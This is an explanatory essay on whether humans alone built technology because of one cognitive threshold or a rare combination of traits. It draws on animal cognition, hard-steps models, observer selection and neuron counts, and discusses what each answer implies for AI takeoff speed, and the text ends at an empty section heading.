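# Why only humans built technology: one cognitive threshold or a rare combination of traits, and what each implies for AI

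## What needs explaining, and what are the two answers?

Humans are the only species on Earth that has developed science and industry. Other animals have large brains, make tools, live in organised groups and learn from one another, and dolphins had large brains millions of years before humans did. But no other animal has built even a furnace or a wheel. Biologists, psychologists and archaeologists have offered many explanations, most of which fall into two groups.

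The *threshold explanation* is that a single mental capability accounts for what only humans achieved, either because it passed a certain level in humans or because only humans acquired it. The *conjunction explanation* is that technology required several separate traits at once, such as free hands, control of fire, cooperative groups, language and long childhoods, and only humans had them all. A *precondition* is a trait or circumstance without which a lineage could not have developed technology, however clever it was.

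People who forecast AI progress took up the question because human evolution is the one known case in which general intelligence of this kind appeared. If a modest enlargement of an ape's brain made science possible, there could also be a *sharp threshold in AI*, a point at which a small addition of computing power, data or technique causes a large, broad increase in what AI can do. *Takeoff speed*, the pace at which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, might then be high. If human success instead depended on hands, fire and slowly gathered knowledge, it would be a much weaker guide to machines.

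### What other animals can do

Laland and Seed (2021) report in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* that fewer than 1% of animal genera use tools, though the usual definition excludes webs and nests. Chimpanzees, which with bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans, have about 20 types of tool and may use up to five for a single goal. The other animals often discussed in this debate are capuchin monkeys, dolphins, elephants, parrots, octopuses and corvids (the crow and jay family), all of which are covered in *Children of time* (2023), a survey of intelligence across the fossil record. New Caledonian crows make fishing probes from hooked twigs and strips of leaf. Goffin's cockatoos make wedges, piercing tools and extracting tools, and use them in sequence as a set. Dolphins have brains four to five times as heavy as their body size would predict, a higher ratio than any living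 primate except humans.

Many of these animals also practise *social learning*, which means learning from other individuals rather than by trial and error. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (Whiten and Rutz, 2025) describes a feeding method in which humpback whales smack the water with their tails to herd fish. Observers first recorded it in one or two whales, and over 26 years it spread to 241 of 653 identified whales, passing between those that associated with each other. Researchers in this field define culture as behaviour that is typical of a group and depends on social learning, and by that definition every main group of vertebrates has some culture.

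The usual candidate for what humans have and other animals lack is *cumulative culture*, knowledge built up over generations beyond what any one individual could invent alone. Even this distinction has become harder to draw. The 2024 paper *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports the finding in its title and also describes how a habit among Japanese macaques changed over decades. In 1953 a young female named Imo began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream to clean off the sand. Within ten years macaques were washing them in seawater between bites, perhaps for the taste, and by the 1980s some were digging pools where thieves could not watch them. Still, nobody has seen an animal tradition keep improving without apparent limit, as human technology does.

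One likely reason is *transmission fidelity*, or how completely a skill or piece of knowledge survives being learned from someone else. If each learner loses a little, improvements disappear as fast as inventors add them. Some animals copy some things very accurately. Whiten and Rutz cite an estimate that house finches copy their songs with more than 99.9% accuracy. But faithful copying of *complex* skills seems rare outside humans, according to *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*.

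### Six million years in outline

A *hominin* is a member of the human lineage after it split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The earliest hominins had brains of about 350 millilitres, somewhat smaller than those of living great apes. By the late Old Stone Age, the average for *Homo sapiens* was 1,499 millilitres. Both figures come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, which spreads this fourfold growth over about seven million years, a little longer than the genetic dates allow. The human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's and three times as many neurons.

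Some hominins do not fit the upward trend. *Homo floresiensis*, which was about a metre tall and lived on the island of Flores between roughly 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, had a brain of only about 430 cubic centimetres. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* states that the species nonetheless made sophisticated tools. Brain volume alone is therefore a poor measure of what a hominin could do.

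### The threshold explanation at its strongest

For decades, the best-known threshold explanations each named one special ability. Some researchers chose recursion, the nesting of phrases inside phrases. Others chose theory of mind, the capacity to predict what others will do from what they know or believe. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, call these "silver bullet" hypotheses and raise several objections. People have to learn language, mathematics and engineering, and infants have none of them, which counts against the idea that evolution supplied the crucial skill ready-made. These skills also differ so much that an inborn gift for grammar would not make anyone good at logic or toolmaking. And because each theory names a different ability as the sole explanation, at most one can be right.

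Cantlon and Piantadosi's own proposal is also a threshold explanation, and a better one. They argue that humans differ from other primates in *information capacity*, the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts. They suggest this is because human fetuses produce cortical neurons for longer than other primate fetuses do, giving the cortex more neurons. This would improve memory, attention and learning together, without a new mental organ having to evolve.

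Haun (2025), in *Uniquely Human Cognition*, illustrates how more of an existing capacity could produce a new ability. To notice that a sequence follows the pattern ABAB, an animal must hold at least four items in memory. With room for only three, it will never see the pattern, however long it practises, but one more slot makes this possible. Cantlon and Piantadosi think much of human thought works this way, with small gains in capacity making whole classes of rules learnable. Their theory also predicts that other species will partly succeed at nearly every test of supposedly human abilities, which is what experimenters keep finding. It also offers a reason why crows do about as well as monkeys and apes on many tasks, since their brains pack neurons at similar densities.

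### The conjunction explanation at its strongest

The biologist E. O. Wilson proposed four evolutionary steps that any species would need to take before it could match human abilities. Scientific American's *Universality of Preadaptation for the Human Condition* reports that the first was life on land. Wilson reasoned that technology cannot advance much beyond simple stone tools without fire, which does not burn under water, so even a highly intelligent dolphin could not smelt copper.

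This view is appealing because other animals could be as intelligent as the experiments suggest and still lack technology, without having a hidden mental deficit. It also explains how something can be rare even if none of its ingredients is rare, although traits that tend to evolve together will coincide more often than their separate odds would suggest. *Children of time* lists general intelligence, social life, tool use and culture as minimal ingredients of human-style culture, and finds that at least some of them evolved repeatedly, often in combination. Open-ended cumulative culture, however, appeared only once.

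If the conjunction explanation is right, the other lineages lacked at least one ingredient, and *Children of time* suggests it was time. Most of the clever lineages acquired these traits within the last 34 million years or so, which is geologically recent, and humans may simply be early. The survey also casts doubt on whether technology requires hands like a primate's, one of the usual ingredients. Crows and cockatoos make complicated tools with their beaks, so such hands can't be strictly necessary, at least for making tools of that kind.

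A more general worry about lists of preconditions is that anyone can keep adding human traits until only humans qualify, so the list will fit any facts. Cantlon and Piantadosi make this complaint about theories that credit humans with a patchwork of separate mental adaptations, which they find unprincipled and unable to predict anything. The complaint applies less to fire, because there is an independent physical argument that metalworking needs heat. Each item needs an argument of that sort.

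### Rarity and sharpness are separate questions

How often lineages reach technology is a separate question from how abruptly the gains follow. Reaching it could be common or rare, and in either case the gains could be sudden or gradual, which makes four possible positions. The threshold explanation therefore doesn't have to mean that human intelligence came both suddenly and easily, and the conjunction explanation doesn't have to mean that it came both slowly and against the odds.

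| Position | Why only humans got there | How the gains arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Common ability with a threshold | Several lineages were on the way and humans arrived first | A small further increase in ability opened up a great deal |
| Rare ability with a threshold | The ability itself was unlikely to evolve | Abruptly, once the ability was present |
| Rare combination, gradual effects | Few lineages ever hold all the preconditions | Each added trait brought a modest gain |
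| Rare combination, rapid growth | Few lineages ever hold all the preconditions | Slowly until the set was complete, then fast |

Cantlon and Piantadosi come closest to the view that humans crossed a threshold in a common ability, because they think evolution can change general capacity fairly easily. They do not estimate how often a lineage would get as far as humans did.

The physicist Brandon Carter held that the ability to build technology was rare. In 1983 he suggested that the path to humans included one or two *hard steps*, changes necessary for human existence that were unlikely to happen in the time a planet stays habitable. One of his candidates was "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, take this to mean some shift in thinking and behaviour after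 the split from chimpanzees. They compared eight publications that propose hard steps, and all eight count the origin of *Homo sapiens*, or something equivalent, as one. But they defend an alternative with no hard steps, in which humans appeared when they did because the Earth's surface had only recently become fit for them. It is difficult to decide between these views partly because of an *observer selection effect*, the bias that arises when evidence can be examined only in places where observers evolved.

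The two combination positions differ over *self-reinforcing feedback*, a process whose results strengthen their own causes. More culture favours better learners, who then add more culture. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe how, on several theories, even small first steps towards human-style learning should start this feedback, and ask why it took hold only in humans. One answer they discuss, from the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, is that the mental abilities needed for such learning are hard to evolve. If the feedback needs several traits before it can start, a lineage could have most of them for millions of years with little effect. Without strong feedback, each trait would bring some benefit as it was added.

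### Sudden in what respect?

"Sudden" can mean three things here, and people arguing about human evolution often switch between them. A change is sudden in *ability* when a small increase in some underlying capacity allows something quite new. It is sudden in *time* when it takes few years or generations, and in *practical results* when population, energy use or technology rises steeply.

In the ABAB example, the ability appears abruptly once memory gains a fourth slot, but gaining that slot could have taken a million years. Brain growth was certainly slow by ordinary standards, but researchers disagree about its pattern. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) separated growth within each species from differences between species. They found that most of the increase happened within species, and that it sped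 up in later lineages. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead emphasizes long periods without change, and concludes that the record does not look like steady growth within species.

Practical results came on a different timetable from brain growth. Average brain size peaked in the late Old Stone Age and has since fallen slightly, so the people who developed farming, writing and the steam engine had slightly smaller brains, on average, than Ice Age hunters. Rapid growth in practical results is therefore not evidence of a recent jump in brain size, and a jump in ability could go unnoticed for a very long time.

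### Why the theories need not exclude one another

Laland and Seed reviewed the evidence on memory, foresight, tool use, problem solving, social understanding, communication and general intelligence. They found no trait that is unique to humans and explains human superiority by itself. For example, western scrub-jays stored extra food in a room where they had learned they would get no breakfast. A crow bent a wire into a hook, a task on which children do no better than tool-using animals until the age of eight or nine. Language comes closest to being unique to humans, but Laland and Seed argue that none of its individual components is unique to humans or to language.

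Laland and Seed think the difference comes from the way abilities strengthen one another. A child who learns words gets better at understanding other people's intentions, and so learns more words. Similar feedback occurs within a culture over its history and, over longer periods, between culture and genes. Laland and Seed infer that humans would have looked less exceptional 50,000 years ago, which puts their view nearer the gradual end of the range. But they also allow that joint attention (two people knowingly attending to the same thing) and language could have been "game changers" that improved all the other abilities. In that case, the combination of traits would itself include a threshold.

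A large brain uses a great deal of energy, and Laland and Seed argue that only animals that learn from one another and forage together can gather enough rich food to support a very large one. If so, the extra capacity that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe itself depended on social learning and foraging together. There may still be a real threshold in capacity, but one that few lineages could get enough food to reach.

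This does not resolve the whole disagreement. Cantlon and Piantadosi think humans are ahead of other animals in basic memory and learning across most tasks. Laland and Seed see little evidence so far that human general-purpose thinking is vastly superior, though they consider it possible, and they warn that comparisons can mislead when one species has had more practice. In one well-known study, a highly trained young chimpanzee beat university students at a test of spatial memory, but students who later received the same training did substantially better than the chimpanzee. Both pairs also cite what appears to be the same experiment, in which some chimpanzees and capuchins solved the first stages of a puzzle box but only children aged three and four reached the last. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute this to a limit on how much information the animals could handle. Laland and Seed emphasize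 that success correlated with imitation, teaching and spoken instruction, both within each species and between them.

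## What would each answer predict, and how much can one case show?

The threshold and conjunction explanations make different predictions about how often technology should appear. The two calculations below show which facts those predictions depend on, using invented numbers because nobody knows the real ones.

### Five traits that have to coincide

Suppose technology requires five traits, and one lineage in 10 has each of them. If the traits are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change the chance of having another, the chance of having all five is (1/10)^5, or 1 in 100,000. Among 1,000 lineages, the expected number with all five would be 0.01, so a planet with that many lineages would be very unlikely to produce even one.

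But traits can also cluster. Suppose one lineage in 10 has the first trait, as before, but each later trait has an even chance of appearing in a lineage that already has the earlier ones. The chance of having all five is then 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 160, so about six of the same 1,000 lineages would have them all. That makes the combination 625 times as common as before, even though each trait alone could still occur in only one lineage in 10. To show that the combination is rare, researchers therefore have to count how often the traits occur together, not only how many animals have free hands or how many use fire.

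Dependence between traits can also make the combination rarer. A lineage that returns to the sea loses access to fire and is also unlikely to retain grasping hands. Culture may make the combination more common, if learning from others makes several of the other traits more useful. Related species complicate the count because they are not separate trials. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all inherited their hands from a common ancestor, so they count as one origin of hands.

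The estimate also depends on how many traits are listed, since a sixth independent trait would lower it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, suspected that many developments in human ancestry were incidental. He saw no obvious reason why civilization could not have arisen among egg-laying animals, and joked that if people had hatched with wings, they would consider wings essential to advanced life. Because we know of only one technological species, all of its traits occur alongside technology, whether or not they helped produce it.

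### Ten lineages approaching a threshold

Suppose that technology needs only one mental capability, and that ten lineages were developing it when humans passed the critical level. Each of the other nine is equally likely to pass that level at any time in the following 50 million years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 0.6% of that period, so the chance that at least one of the nine would have passed it by now is only about 5% (1 − 0.994⁹). The average wait for a second technological lineage would be five million years.

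The fact that only humans built technology is therefore weak evidence against a threshold. Humans would almost certainly be alone if technology needs a very rare combination of traits, and they would be alone 95% of the time under this version of the threshold explanation. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally probable should end up only about 51% confident in the rare combination.

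This result depends on how close together in time the lineages would cross the threshold. If the other nine were all due to cross within three million years, there would be a 61% chance that at least one had done so by now, and the fact that only humans have crossed would be real evidence against the theory. That evidence therefore counts more heavily against the threshold explanation if it includes the claim that dolphins, crows and apes are all close to crossing.

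Even 5% may be too high, because one technological species can prevent another from appearing. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that humans have caused mass extinctions and firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool user. If the first technological species on a planet usually prevents others from appearing, nearly every such species will be alone on its planet, however easily technological species evolve.

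The absence of technological species before humans is weaker evidence than it might seem, because any species that is first on its planet will find no predecessors. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, a much longer period than 300,000 years. But if some dinosaur lineage had developed industry, humans would probably not be here to ask the question. The first technological species can still learn something from how late it arrived, and this is the basis of Carter's hard-steps model.

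### How the hard-steps model works

Carter compared the roughly 4 billion years evolution took to produce humans with the roughly 10 billion years the Sun burns steadily. An intelligent species might typically take far less than 10 billion years to evolve, far more, or about the same. A close match seemed unlikely in advance because the speed of evolution and the lifetimes of stars have unrelated causes. If the typical time were far shorter, humans should have appeared much earlier, so Carter concluded that it is probably far longer. Intelligence would then never appear on most planets, and on the few where it did, there would be no reason to expect it especially early.

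*Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) illustrates a hard step with dice. Two sixes in a row are easy to get in hundreds of throws, but they would count as a hard step if there were time for only a dozen.

The mathematics is fairly simple. If a step has a small, constant chance of happening each year, the chance that it has happened by time t grows in proportion to t. If n such steps must happen in order, the chance that all of them are complete grows in proportion to t multiplied by itself n times. The model then considers only the few planets where all n steps happen before the planet becomes uninhabitable. On those planets, Watson gives the expected time of step m as

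m × t_h / (n + 1)

where t_h is the planet's habitable lifetime. With four steps and five billion years, the steps would come on average after one, two, three and four billion years, leaving a billion at the end.

The difficulty of each step does not appear in the formula. Shulman and Bostrom explain why with an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error and only the successes become known. One lock takes 10 hours on average and another takes 100. Among the successes, both will seem to have taken a fraction of an hour, as would a lock that takes a million years on average, because everyone who got stuck dropped out of the sample.

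Researchers estimate the number of hard steps from how far through the Earth's habitable period humans appeared. On Carter's original figures, humans appeared nearly halfway through, which fits one or two steps. Later climate studies suggested that the Earth will become too hot much sooner, giving a habitable lifetime of 5 or 6 billion years. That puts humans more than three-quarters of the way through, which raised the estimate. In 2007 Carter put the number between four and eight and favoured five or six.

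### Watson's correction for delays

In the original model, the next step can happen as soon as the previous one is complete. Watson argues that on Earth some steps took hundreds of millions of years to have their full effect. Bacteria were releasing oxygen through photosynthesis about half a billion years before it built up in the air. Eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have nuclei, existed for a billion years or more before their diversification helped transform the planet and large animals appeared.

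Watson therefore adds periods during which the next step cannot happen. If these delays add up to Δ, chance has only t_h − Δ in which to operate, and the expected time of the last step becomes

(n × t_h + Δ) / (n + 1)

Watson puts the arrival of humans 80% of the way through Earth's habitable lifetime of about 5.7 billion years. The original formula then gives four hard steps. The corrected formula, with 1.5 billion years of delays, gives about 2.7, which Watson reports as between two and three. The arrival of humans is one of these steps, so only one or two remain for the earlier history of life. Watson's candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of eukaryotes.

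These estimates are imprecise because the steps scatter widely around their expected times. Shulman and Bostrom cite a calculation by Hanson that assumes seven steps and 1.1 billion habitable years still to come. Of the planets that produced intelligent life, 21% would have done so as early as the Earth did, which makes the Earth's timing unusual but not nearly unusual enough to rule out seven steps.

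### What was the last step?

The breakthrough in brain development that Carter proposes would be a threshold. In his 2007 paper, he identifies the last step with the large brain that intelligent observers need, though later in the paper he describes the same step as the emergence of civilization. Watson instead proposes a conjunction, an unlikely "combination of characteristics that separate us from our close animal relatives". Both proposals explain the same step in the same model.

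Timing cannot show which answer is right, because the formula contains only the step's position, the total number of steps and the habitable lifetime. A single reorganization of the brain and the meeting of five ordinary traits in one lineage might each have a one-in-a-million chance of happening while a planet stays habitable. On the planets where either event happened, it would tend to happen at the same point in the planet's habitable lifetime.

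Biologists have also suggested such combinations for other events. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* describes some innovations as "Black Swan events", which happened only once because they required many factors.

The model does count against one version of the conjunction explanation, in which each of the traits was a hard step. Hard steps tend to be hundreds of millions of years apart or more, so Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one has happened in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. If upright walking, control of fire and language all arose after that split, they can't all have been hard steps. The conjunction explanation could still be right if each trait was fairly likely and only the combination was improbable.

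### Mills and colleagues' reply

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence typically evolves quickly, partly because he could think of hardly any reason for humans to have taken so long. Mills and colleagues reply that geology offers several possible reasons, including a lack of oxygen. Long-term human habitation needs at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, and open-air fire needs about 88%. The atmosphere did not reliably reach such levels until 420 to 400 million years ago, when about 91% of Earth's history to date had already passed.

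If conditions became suitable 400 million years ago and last another billion years, humans arrived less than a third of the way through. A single hard step is equally likely to fall anywhere in the available period, so when humans arrived gives no particular reason to believe in even one. Carter had considered a similar objection in 2007. He calculated that if favourable conditions began about a billion years ago and will last about another billion, the estimate returns to one or two hard steps. But he preferred to treat the rise of oxygen as a hard step or the direct result of one, which keeps the longer period. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an oxygen-rich atmosphere was likely.

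Mills and colleagues question the assumption that the supposed hard steps happened only once, though they do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. The assumption matters because a truly improbable event should not happen twice on one planet.

### Lost evidence and lost competitors

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued in 2006 that many innovations look unique only because evidence of other cases has disappeared. Live Science reports that he compared 23 innovations that biologists considered unique with 55 that had evolved more than once. Most of the unique ones were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones were much younger. The loss of old evidence is a more plausible explanation for this pattern than evolution becoming more repetitive.

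Mills and colleagues describe another part of his study, which looked at lineages that had independently evolved the same innovation fairly recently. One such innovation was a shell tooth that some marine snails use in hunting. Between 50 and 75% of such lineages with a fossil record contained five species or fewer. A group that small could easily die out, and if it lived a billion years ago, we might never know it had existed.

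Human language is a difficult case for this argument. Live Science notes that it was the exception among the unique innovations because it is recent, so evidence of other cases has had much less time to disappear. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, Vermeij still thinks language is such a good idea that it would appear again, in a somewhat different form, if the history of life were rerun. He may be right, but this is a judgement about how useful language is, and the fossil record contains no second example.

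Competition could explain why even a recent innovation looks unique. Bacteria evolved ways to get energy from light at least twice, using different pigments. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that these two groups filled the available niches, leaving no room for newcomers. So an innovation can appear only once or twice even if it is easy to evolve.

Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may similarly have evolved several times among hominins, or among primates more generally, before humans drove the other lineages to extinction. Researchers still debate whether humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction. The idea is plausible partly because related lineages start with similar genes and traits. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* cites research in which the longer lineages had been separate, the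 less likely they were to repeat an adaptation by the same genetic route. A second technological species was therefore most likely to evolve among humans' closest relatives, most of which are now extinct.

Mills and colleagues also raise the possibility of an industrial civilization hundreds of millions of years ago whose traces geologists could no longer recognize. There is no evidence that one existed, and the suggestion mainly shows how little geologists can rule out from very old rocks.

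Another of their arguments is weaker against the conjunction explanation. Like Laland and Seed, they find most of the ingredients of human intelligence in other animals, so they doubt that human intelligence was a hard step. This is a reasonable objection to a theory in which one ingredient was nearly impossible to evolve. But in the example of five independent traits, each trait was fairly common and the combination still occurred in only 1 lineage in 100,000.

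### Why human evolution is biased evidence

Carter explained observer selection with a barn that is losing wheat. The culprits could be mice or rats. The owner sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small to catch rats, this result doesn't favour either explanation, because the trap would have caught a mouse in either case unless mice were very rare. Similarly, people can only find themselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved, whether it evolves on most Earth-like planets or almost none.

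Shulman and Bostrom apply this to a common argument about AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. Their argument assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom compare a world in which most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one in which only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, every civilization finds that evolution succeeded on its own planet.

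Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence can favour either possibility, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. God creates 10 people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and 1,000 if it lands tails. Someone who knows this finds that their room number is between 1 and 10.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were drawn at random from all the observers who exist. Everyone has a low room number after heads, but only 1% of people do after tails, so a low number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that existing is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This favours tails by a factor of 100, which cancels the first effect and leaves the odds even.

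The self-indication assumption very strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a confident conclusion from almost no evidence. The self-sampling assumption alone, applied to observers who evolved intelligence, does not favour either the view that intelligence evolves easily or the view that it rarely evolves, so anyone who relies on it needs other evidence.

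The most useful evidence comes from animals outside the human line, because humans would have existed whether or not those animals became clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Complex learning, memory and tool use later evolved in both lines, and in crows and elephants. It therefore probably did not take extraordinary luck for animals with these abilities to evolve from ones with simple nervous systems.

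In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three ways to interpret these cases. Human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve. There may be a hard step between the level of a crow or chimpanzee and that of a human. Or the wormlike ancestor may already have had an unusually extensible nervous system, and all its clever descendants inherited that lucky advantage. If there is a hard step between crows and humans, it could be evolving one mental capability or a combination of traits. Clever animals help show where the difficulty lies, but not which of these it is.

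The bias would matter a great deal to engineers who tried to copy evolution directly. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. Better methods could reduce this by many orders of magnitude. But if intelligence appears on only a tiny fraction of planets, repeating Earth's history once would probably fail to produce it, and succeeding reliably would take far more computation.

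They conclude overall that observer selection does not "cripple" the evolutionary argument, though other objections remain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the paper as valuable for identifying which facts about evolution provide unbiased evidence.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

Astronomers may eventually find out whether there are hard steps. Watson expects planets with abundant oxygen from photosynthesis to be extremely rare. Finding oxygen together with a gas such as methane would be strong evidence against this; oxygen alone would be weaker evidence because it can have non-biological sources. Mills and colleagues predict that if there are no hard steps, signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. These observations bear on how rare technology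 is, but we could not tell from a distant radio signal whether its senders had needed one special capability or five separate traits.

To separate the threshold and conjunction explanations, researchers need cases in which the proposed causes come apart.

| Observation | If one mental capability made the difference | If several separate traits had to combine |
|---|---|---|
| Clever animals without hands, fire or another precondition | They lack the capability even on tests that do not require the missing trait | Some match humans on such tests but still build little |
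| Animals that people raise, teach and equip | They stop at a limit that extra help does not remove | They advance much further once people supply what was missing |
| Traits across many lineages | Lineages with all the other traits still lack technology | The full set almost never occurs outside humans |
| Hominins with similar bodies and ways of life but different brains | Technology changes when the capability appears | Technology can change when the last trait arrives, without a change in the brain |
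| Genetic differences between humans and other apes | Changes affecting one capability explain most of the gap | Important changes also affect the body, childhood and social life |

Some of these tests are less decisive than they look. An animal can fail because the task suits human senses or hands. A sudden burst of new tools could come from either a new mental capability or the last of several necessary traits, so researchers would have to find out what changed beforehand.

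The clearest evidence against a particular list of preconditions would be a lineage that met every condition on it for a long time and still developed no technology. The list would then be missing something, quite possibly a mental capability. An animal with human-like general ability but no technology would be equally strong evidence that ability alone is not enough.

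## Could a larger brain have been enough?

The simplest threshold explanation is that humans have the same kind of brain as other primates, with more capacity. On this view, the machinery that lets a monkey compare two objects can also do algebra once there is enough of it. Elephants and many whales have larger brains than humans, but whether this refutes the explanation depends on how researchers measure capacity. The best-known measure is the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception, memory and planning.

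### How researchers count neurons

The older method of counting brain cells, stereology, involves cutting a brain into thin slices, counting the cells in small samples under a microscope and scaling up the count. In the early 2000s the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a quicker method, the isotropic fractionator, which SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved* describes as a recipe for brain soup. She hardened the tissue with formaldehyde and mashed it in detergent into a uniform liquid. This destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, and each neuron has only one nucleus. One dye makes every nucleus visible and a second marks those from neurons, so counting the marked nuclei in a few drops gives an estimate of the number of neurons in the entire brain.

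Brains of equal weight can hold very different numbers of neurons. Rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so a capybara's brain is 190 times as large as a mouse's but has only 22 times as many neurons. Primate neurons stay small in larger brains. A human brain weighs 190 times as much as a marmoset's and has 134 times as many neurons, about 86 billion in total. A rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh 35 kilograms. The anthropologist Robert Barton accepts that primates pack their neurons more densely, but he wanted data from more species before accepting that their neuron counts also rise faster with brain size.

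Researchers had long corrected brain weight for body weight, on the assumption that a large body needs a large brain to run it. That correction puts squirrel monkeys level with chimpanzees. SAPIENS reports a 2014 study in which Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 36 species, for example by seeing whether an animal would reach calmly around a transparent barrier to get food. Chimpanzees did far better than squirrel monkeys, and absolute brain volume predicted the scores best. Herculano-Houzel later found that the number of cortical neurons predicted the scores about as well, and that it also explained why some birds scored well. A Eurasian jay's brain is smaller than a walnut but has nearly 530 million neurons in the part that corresponds to the cortex. Self-control is only one skill, but these results are at least a reason to compare species by cortical neurons that doesn't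 depend on the measure ranking humans first.

The elephant shows why a brain's total neuron count is a poor guide. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one male African elephant, three times the human total. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and the extra neurons may serve the trunk or communication by very low sounds. The elephant's cortex weighed twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, against an average of 16.3 billion in humans.

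Chimpanzees have 6 to 7 billion neurons in the cortex, so humans have about two and a half times as many. The human figure is uncertain, though. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the whole brain could have anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. In the study with the lowest average, individuals ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, which overlaps the 8 to 9 billion estimated for gorillas and orangutans. Some of that spread may be measurement error, but if it isn't, healthy people differ from one another by nearly as much as the average person differs from a chimpanzee.

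*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain has the weight and proportions expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that constrains other apes. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute that number to the longer production of neurons before birth. According to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, this longer production may have required only slight changes in gene regulation.

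Discover's *the long journey to complex thought* raises the common objection that some regions grew more than others, so a human brain is more than an enlarged chimpanzee brain. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that the front of the cortex expanded along a trend that had already begun in an ancestor shared with other apes. Larger primate brains also have more specialized areas, about 270 in macaques and 360 in humans, so growth in brain size has always included some extra organization.

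### Do large dolphins have more cortical neurons than humans?

Pilot whales, which are large dolphins, could disprove this account. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used stereology on ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, almost twice the human number. They concluded that neuron counts cannot explain why humans outthink whales and dolphins.

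Herculano-Houzel's group expected a number more than ten times lower. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, also from 2014, predicted that whales would follow the same rules as hoofed mammals, their closest land relatives, which would give a pilot whale only about 3 billion cortical neurons. The group later tested the idea on a minke whale. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) dissolved half the brain, dividing the cortex into 148 blocks and counting the neurons in each. They arrived at 3.2 billion cortical neurons for the whole brain, close to the 3.4 billion predicted for a non-primate cortex of that weight. An earlier team using stereology had estimated 12.8 billion for the same species.

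| Animal | Typical brain weight | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion (12.8 by stereology) |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
| Pilot whale | about 3,600 g | 37.2 billion by stereology; about 3 predicted |

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the higher counts to sparse sampling. The earlier minke whale team examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 sections and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Sparse sampling is only part of the explanation, because small random samples should produce errors in both directions, yet the estimates for all ten pilot whales were between 29 and 46 billion. A consistent tenfold error would need a systematic cause, such as sampling too much from dense regions. Neither method seems to be wrong in general,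 since Miller, Balaram and colleagues got similar results from both on a chimpanzee's visual cortex (*Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, 2014).

The lower count for the minke whale is more convincing because it covers an entire half of the brain and matches an earlier prediction, although it comes from a single animal. The question is still open for dolphins. The low number for pilot whales, which are dolphins, is a prediction, and checking it would require dissolving a dolphin's brain and counting the cells.

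### How a small increase could change what is possible

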